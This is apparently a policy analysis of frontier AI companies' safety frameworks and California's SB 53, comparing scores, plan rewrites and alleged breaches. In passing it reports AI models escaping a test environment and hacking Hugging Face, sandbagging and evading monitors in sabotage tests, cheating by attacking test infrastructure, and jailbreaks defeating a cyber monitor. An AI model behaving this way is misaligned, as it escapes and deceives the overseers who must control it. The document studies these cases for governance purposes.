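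Companies also differ in what they commit to do when a model crosses a risk threshold. xAI leaves itself free to decide whether to act at all. OpenAI uses firmer language, but reaching its top tier does not by itself block a release. Staff use "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, then decide whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The framework gives no number for acceptable risk, so two OpenAI executives could disagree about releasing a model after reading the same test results, and both be following the framework.

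Thresholds can prompt action before a model crosses them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the company's cyber threshold but set off an earlier alert. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025), an evidence sheet for its index. A company can also act where its plan has no threshold. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of zero-day flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. These abilities look much like the ones described in OpenAI's highest tier. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold, but the company judged the model too consequential to release without tight restrictions.

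### How SaferAI scored twelve plans

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, carried out the most detailed comparison. They scored all twelve plans against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them and deciding how much is acceptable, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought were more important.

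Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states, for every type of risk, the most harm it is willing to accept, even if only by describing a scenario. Meta scored 75% because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI scored 50% because its figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion covers misuse but not loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

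The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A plan gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it covers the subject in a structured way but with important gaps. One researcher initially scored three of the groups and a second scored governance. Two others then checked every score for consistency.

A company that writes "we may consider" an action scores lower than one that writes "we will". The researchers do not deduct a fixed amount for weaker wording, but two revised plans show its effect. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. By August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications, and its scores for outside checking fell. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument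 that a model is safe enough, through further testing. It later wrote that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary", and lost marks for monitoring.

The penalty for loose wording makes sense if the plan is meant to hold a company to account, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something. But it is a weaker measure of how careful the company is, since a cautious engineer might use "may" because nobody knows yet which safeguard will work. Stelling and colleagues allow for this on some criteria by giving credit for outside audits, which can verify what a company does even when its published plan is vague.

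### What the scores show

| Company | Governance | Safeguards | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
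| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of each | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The best plan scored about four times as high as the worst, but earned only a third of the available marks. Scores varied more on single topics. On security measures, including protecting model weights, they ranged from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon. Amazon spent nearly three pages on the subject and named its encryption standards, which gives readers something to check. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which doesn't.

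For the last row, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria and combined these with the usual weights. Those scores would include, for example, G42's 90% for promising yearly outside audits and OpenAI's 90% for its committee of safety advisers. A company that copied the best available text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Since at least one company has already published each of these passages, the others cannot easily argue that nobody could write them. They could still argue that a passage suits one company better than another, or that a company further from the frontier can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep its promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than the five leading developers.

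The composite is highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for analysing risks, at 39%. There is no established way to decide how much risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable, but companies can appoint risk officers, board committees and auditors, as banks do. Even so, eight of the twelve plans scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored 0% for internal audit.

On some subjects, every company did poorly. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. None gave more than a token measure of how well its safeguards against misuse had to work, such as a maximum success rate for users trying to get round them. For measures against losing control of a model, the median score was 6%. Anthropic, for instance, committed to making an "affirmative case" that such a model was safe, but did not explain how.

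Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised rather than what they did, so a company with strong safeguards but a short plan would score badly, while one that ignored its own detailed plan would score well. They also scored whether a process was present without judging its quality. A company could earn high marks for defining a threshold even if it set it so high that no dangerous model would reach it in time. The totals were low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades.

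The rankings depend on the method too. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, another rating project that also considers what companies do outside their plans, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42 came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its plan. A company has an obvious advantage if it gets advice from the organisation that will later assess it, though this doesn't show bias.

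### Ratings since SB 53 took effect

Most of the plans that SaferAI scored predate SB 53. For Anthropic, the researchers scored the voluntary policy of May 2025 rather than the new compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. The 34% score therefore does not apply to the document that binds Anthropic in California.

The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), shortly before the law took effect, and again in July 2026. A panel of independent experts gives each company a letter grade based on four indicators, which cover the same subjects as SaferAI's groups.

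| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

Grades rose for two of the five American companies, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Their average went from 1.90 to 1.94 on the index's numerical scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The quality of frameworks therefore did not clearly rise in the first months of SB 53, while the gap between the best and worst companies grew from 1.0 to 1.7.

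These grades are too coarse to be strong evidence of the law's effect. The experts choose their own weights, so a single step up or down may mean little. Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D- without publishing a framework. OpenAI published its legal framework six days before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the panel had little time to absorb it. European rules were also taking effect, so even a large improvement would have had more than one possible cause.

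In its written comments, the panel said companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 does not require any of these in a particular form. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisers, and could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release if senior executives objected. They found no procedure at xAI linking its thresholds to release decisions.

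### Separate documents for the law

A company can limit which of its commitments are legally binding by choosing which document to offer as its legal framework. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise existing practices, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. It then wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI did much the same with its Frontier Governance Framework and its older Preparedness Framework.

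OpenAI says it designed the legal document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and will keep using the voluntary one to manage the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures rather than expand it to cover every obligation. It also wants to be able to describe what it considers best practice even where the law requires something different.

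Gallagher sees the arrangement as a way round the law. The compliance framework, which California can enforce, is "significantly thinner" than the policy as it then stood, she writes, and defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards. The detailed promises are in a document that the state cannot enforce. She fears that other developers will follow if the company with the strongest reputation for safety treats a binding law as a reason to promise as little as possible.

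The companies' explanation is partly convincing. SB 53 defines catastrophe differently and covers dangers that a company may not consider its highest priority. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The compliance framework adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. The compliance framework is therefore broader, even if it commits the company to less on each subject.

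But different definitions do not require the legal document to be weaker. Anthropic could have copied its detailed safeguards against biological weapons into the compliance framework and added a section on cyberattacks. Under the earlier model of promises, a company might not do this because the risk of a fine can make a burdensome promise no longer worth making. A company with two documents can leave that promise out of the legal one and still earn goodwill by making it in the voluntary one, provided that readers do not care which document it appears in.

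The public may lose less than this implies. If the law had made every published promise enforceable, the companies might have deleted the detailed ones, and employees could no longer have cited them. SB 53's ban on materially false statements also applies to the voluntary document, so Anthropic could be breaking the law if its voluntary policy described a safeguard as already in place when it was not. A promise about what it will do next year is much harder to challenge as false.

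### Rewriting the plan

A company can also change the plan itself. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their plans without clear justification. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. In the next version, it changed this to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models.

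xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them. An outsider cannot tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because they were badly designed or because its model had passed them.

The most debated rewrite is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had called the earlier policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. In version 3.0, it moved the more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

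It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model (one able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one) and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one competitor with such a model cannot show that the risk is contained.

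In return, Anthropic added duties to publish. It must issue a risk report every three to six months that covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". An outside expert must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

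### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

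Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had come to think the old promises distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but he expected the risk of such decisions to grow.

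The earlier model of promises left out this problem. A company that would lose a lot by keeping a promise can keep it, break it, or decide that the condition for acting has not been met. The company gives up nothing by choosing the third option, and outsiders can rarely prove it wrong when the tests are ambiguous and the company runs them. The more it would lose by keeping the promise, the stronger its reason to read the evidence this way.

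Karnofsky also argues that the old policy changed what the company did. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons without a policy very like it. The work needed many teams that had other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. After Anthropic published a report on these safeguards in 2025, colleagues who wanted to change them often heard that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He credits these effects to goals that were ambitious but achievable, and thinks the pause added little. Karnofsky was responsible for the change in policy, but he could see how the old one worked, and his account includes its failures.

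Gallagher draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same account. She thinks the pressure shows what happens when companies write their own rules and judge their own performance. She agrees with Karnofsky that one company cannot bear the burden of strict promises alone, and concludes that an outside body should write the standards and apply them to everyone. Karnofsky doesn't reject regulation, and he accepts that "we can't leave this up to the companies". They disagree mainly about whether a promise the company would probably have abandoned was worth keeping in the meantime.

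*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by Williams and Freund, cautiously sides with Anthropic. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and its old policy contained an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second allowed it to lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund therefore say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The change did not reduce any protection already in place.

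They still see real losses. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have caused a scandal, and disclosing high risk in a report that defends the release will not have the same effect. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could easily have made firm promises, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the goals in its roadmap. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, though it did not establish that they were following Anthropic. Its panel nevertheless raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks, while urging it to restore its pause pledge.

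SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and would not have even if the policy had been its legal framework, because the Act lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it explains the change. Anthropic published its reasons on the day of the change, although no law required it to justify changes to a voluntary policy. Gallagher is right that the law leaves this gap, but the gap would exist even if a developer had only one document.

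Frequent changes also make it harder for outsiders to know what a company currently promises. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, with marked-up copies showing the changes in most of them, but anyone checking whether the company kept a promise first has to work out which version applied at the time.

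## Whether AI companies have followed their published plans

Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own safety plans. Most accusations come from the Midas Project, which looks for breaches and has little reason to publicise the promises companies keep. No court has yet ruled on any of the four main disputes, but outsiders can compare each accusation with the wording of the plan and what the company published about the model.

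| Model | Release | SB 53 in force? | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | No | xAI released it although it exceeded the company's limit on lying |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Yes | OpenAI had not put promised safeguards against misalignment in place |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | Yes | Google relied on tests of an earlier model |
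| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | June to September 2026 | Yes | OpenAI did not publish the risk tiers in its plan |

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark of how often models lie. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such models, because they act on a computer as well as answering questions.

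She has a point, since a coding model that lies about what it has changed could do more damage than a chatbot that lies about history. But if xAI's plan didn't already exempt specialised models when the company made the promise, xAI broke that promise, however sensible an exemption might have been. The plan specifies the test and the limit, so its wording on which models it covers should be enough to settle the dispute.

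xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but her account makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. A model that lied in almost half of the test therefore complied with the plan. Had SB 53 been in force and the limit been part of xAI's legal framework, the Attorney General could have challenged the release of Grok Code Fast 1, but not xAI's choice of 50 percent.

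### Misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. It lists several safeguards for models with High cybersecurity ability, including protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", which means wide use inside OpenAI. Without this protection, a model that is good at hacking might get round the restrictions and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control it.

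On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only by reviewing it afterwards. It acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal report on its safeguards for internal use.

OpenAI argued that it did not need such a report. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson said that indirect tests and internal experts' judgement had shown that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, according to Nolan (2026), in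 *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The Midas Project rejected this reading. It argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

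The framework gives each side some support. In the entry on High cyber ability, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that explains the danger, but the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition, which favours the critics. A separate table, on abilities that OpenAI was still researching, favours OpenAI because it gives a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy when a model also has High ability in some area. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post by an outsider on the forum LessWrong, was written before anyone had a stake in how the clause was read. It lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber ability, followed by the word "probably".

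The critics' reading of the safeguards column is the more natural one, though the wording is ambiguous. The bigger weakness in OpenAI's defence is that, on its reading, the duty begins only once OpenAI finds that a model is autonomous, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. The critics' stricter reading would still have let OpenAI argue that a model is safe because it cannot act autonomously, since the framework allows that argument in a report on safeguards. But OpenAI would have had to write down its evidence and submit it to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such reports.

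The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw it keep making progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

To settle the legal question, California would first have to establish which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February, since the company did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. If the Preparedness Framework was that document, a court could decide what the clause meant. Drafts from April 2025 might show whether OpenAI intended the condition from the start, and the Safety Advisory Group's records might show whether anyone considered autonomy before the release. If OpenAI had no published framework, it would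 have broken a different part of the law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that several experts also thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed, but he pointed out that OpenAI might be able to dispute this. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the hack might not have included the most severe kind.

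### Google's tests of Deep Think

In its plan, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

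A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, so customers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The test scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because they compare a special mode with an ordinary model. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer.

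Google's first answer does not resolve the dispute either, because its promise depends on how much an update improves performance, regardless of the underlying model. Its second answer matters more. If Google ran the further evaluations before the launch, it may well have kept its promise, since the clause Gallagher quotes calls for evaluations and does not mention publishing them. Google could settle most of the dispute by disclosing which model Deep Think used, when it ran the tests and what they found. If Deep Think used a new frontier model, SB 53 required Google to publish a transparency report when customers first got access, so a system card published a week later would have been too late.

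### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI's legal framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI promised to give each new model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk but did not. She found no tiers in the system cards for the June preview of GPT-5.6, its full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

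The framework is less definite than the complaint suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation because it considered its approach exploratory.

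For two of the categories, the public may also have lost little information, because OpenAI published ratings under its older Preparedness Framework, which defines the matching levels in almost the same way. A reader who knows that Astra is rated Critical for cyber ability can work out that it belongs in tier three, the top cyber tier. The High level for biological and chemical weapons likewise corresponds to tier two.

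The older framework has no rating for loss of control. Under the legal framework, a model belongs in tier two if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by hiding its intentions from staff who monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could perform badly on purpose without being caught when testers told it to, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. Without a published tier, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI regards this as "reliably" evading detection.

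OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said its legal framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations. That description is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its framework as well as use it to explain its practices.

The dispute would depend largely on OpenAI's Safety and Security Model Report. According to the framework, OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in this report, which is its transparency report under SB 53. If the report for Astra gives a tier for loss of control, OpenAI at least carried out the assessment it had described. But the Act requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers loss of control. The Attorney General could therefore argue that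 OpenAI had to publish a summary on loss of control whether or not it had promised to publish tiers. OpenAI could answer that the alignment and monitoring pages of its system card are that summary.

### Safeguards that companies did switch on

Disputed cases cannot show how often companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues examined this more systematically in 2025 by scoring companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. This result is hard to interpret because a company may keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves, and outsiders can't distinguish secrecy from neglect. For example, the security passage in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex mentions access controls and monitoring in general terms, and refers to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a product from the previous July. OpenAI had apparently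 reused an old text, which reveals little about how well it protected the new model.

Companies have also taken precautions because their plans called for them, though these attracted less attention than the disputes. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model also involved in an alleged breach. It used three kinds of test to decide whether a model might have High cyber ability: hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and full attacks on simulated networks. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three and succeeded in 80 percent of the network scenarios, up from 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

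The safeguards changed how customers could use the model. An automated monitor checked conversations about cybersecurity and could send risky requests to a weaker model. People who often used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity to keep full access. These are substantive changes in practice, and customers could see some of them.

OpenAI's safeguards did not stop every attack. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a safeguard on many different requests, and found six that worked completely against the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided these findings did not justify delaying the release, partly because it could still detect and ban people who used such prompts. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.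 The company could therefore follow this part of its plan while testers were still defeating one of the main safeguards.

The example that most disrupted a company's work is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and described delays to parts of the model's development and release. The company released Astra two days later, but at first allowed only a small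 group of testers to use its most advanced cyber abilities.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its plan exactly. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls. This was consistent with the clause if the controls it announced on 7 August met a Critical standard, but outsiders had little basis for judging whether they did. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision.

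The precautions were still burdensome. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. When a monitor raised its most serious kind of alert, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI also reported that its new model, Astra, behaved better than its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and later added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable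 elsewhere. OpenAI also changed its training in many ways between the two models, so the test does not show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the plan.

### Whether the law caused these precautions

AI companies were acting on their safety plans before California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, almost two years before the state passed the law. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). OpenAI responded to Astra in the same way, adding protections because its tests could not rule out a dangerous ability.

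OpenAI's three announcements about Astra cite the Preparedness Framework and do not mention SB 53. Its legal framework would not have required the halt. The fine is also an unlikely motive, because the maximum of $1 million per violation is probably small compared with the "great cost and delays" to its research that OpenAI described.

The July hack probably influenced OpenAI more than the law did, and it makes even the plan's effect hard to isolate. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the hack to secure its research systems, and it might have done so without any framework. One later step is easier to attribute to the plan. After the hack, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, and of tests in which those models used tools. Once it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it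 extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The rating gave staff a reason to tighten the rules again, although the hack may have made them more willing to do so.

The contrast with Anthropic also suggests that SB 53 was not the deciding factor. Axios notes that Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause in February, yet OpenAI partly carried out a similar pledge under the same law. The federal government may have had more influence, since it was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI told it about the delay in advance. A White House official described this as voluntary.

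Publishing test results was not new either. OpenAI had done so for models such as GPT-4o, and in April 2025 its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* promised to keep publishing findings with each frontier release. SB 53 may still make it harder for OpenAI to stop publishing them, or to drop a safeguard, because employees can cite the law in internal disputes. To find out whether this happened with Astra, a researcher would need to know whether anyone at OpenAI raised SB 53 when the company was deciding what to pause. Comparing OpenAI with a similar developer that SB 53 doesn't cover would also help, but companies with models as capable as Astra are almost certain to meet the law's thresholds.

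### Which failures the law can reach

A law that leaves the content of plans to companies is easiest to enforce when a required document is missing, because outsiders can see that it is missing without having to interpret the company's promises. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53 in July 2026 by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. If no report existed, the breach would be simple to prove. The complaint about OpenAI's tiers would be harder to prove, because OpenAI published long system cards and the Act does not require tiers. A court would have to decide how much a summary must contain.

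Prosecutors can also use SB 53 against a company that ignores a clear clause, provided the clause is in the framework the company publishes under the law. xAI's limit on lying is the kind of promise they could enforce, since it names a test and a number. But a company that expects to exceed its limit can raise it first and publish a reason within 30 days. xAI could have added an exemption for coding models before it released Grok Code Fast 1. The law would have required it to disclose the change, and customers and journalists could have objected, but xAI could still have sold the model.

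Vague clauses are the hardest to enforce, and they may be common. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the plan does not commit the company to any particular safeguards in practice. Astra shows that a company may still take burdensome precautions under such a plan. But to enforce a vague clause, a prosecutor would have to convince a court that it had a definite meaning, even if the company that wrote it claimed to have meant something else. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements about risk and does not mention departures from a framework, so an honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The court would first have to find that OpenAI had departed from its plan.

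Google promised to test again after a "material increase in performance", but its plan gives no number for what counts as material. A court could order Google to reveal which model Deep Think used and when Google ran its tests, which a watchdog cannot do. The court would still have to decide how large an increase is material.

A dispute over wording can also weaken the plan. OpenAI promised to write its narrower reading into future versions of the Preparedness Framework, so critics of a similar release may later have no clause to cite. Companies could learn from a court ruling how definite their promises have to be, but California's first major case against OpenAI may not produce such a ruling. The state sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, relying on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it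 endangered the public* (2026).

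## How much a published plan tells outsiders about practice

Watchdogs have compared plans with conduct for only a handful of AI models, so readers such as investors, officials and journalists usually have to decide how much of a plan to believe without knowing whether the company follows it. A published clause is evidence about practice, but its strength depends on whether companies that don't follow such a clause would publish it too.

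### What a clause is worth as evidence

Suppose a company writes that it tests its safeguards before every release. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often companies that test would publish the sentence divided by how often companies that don't test would. If the ratio is 1, the reader learns nothing from the sentence about whether the company tests. The higher the ratio is above 1, the more confident the reader should become that it does.

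In an illustrative group of 100 companies, 50 test their safeguards. Of those 50, 90 percent say in their published plans that they test, but so do 80 percent of the other 50, which makes 45 true claims and 40 false ones. A reader who sees the claim should therefore raise the probability that the company tests from 50 percent to only about 53 percent (45 out of 85), because companies that test are only about 1.1 times as likely to make the claim as companies that don't (90 divided by 80).

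Now suppose that somebody checks these claims and exposes the false ones, so that only 20 percent of the companies that don't test risk publishing the sentence. There are still 45 true claims, but only 10 false ones. The ratio is now 4.5, and the sentence raises the probability that a company tests to about 82 percent.

| | Companies that publish the clause | Chance that a company tests if it published the clause | Chance if it did not |
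|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 45 that test, 40 that don't | 53% | 33% |
| Somebody checks | 45 that test, 10 that don't | 82% | 11% |

When nobody checks, a reader learns more from a missing testing clause than from a published one. A missing clause lowers the probability that the company tests from 50 to about 33 percent, while a published one raises it by only 3 points. This is because almost every company includes the clause, and companies that don't test are twice as likely to leave it out.

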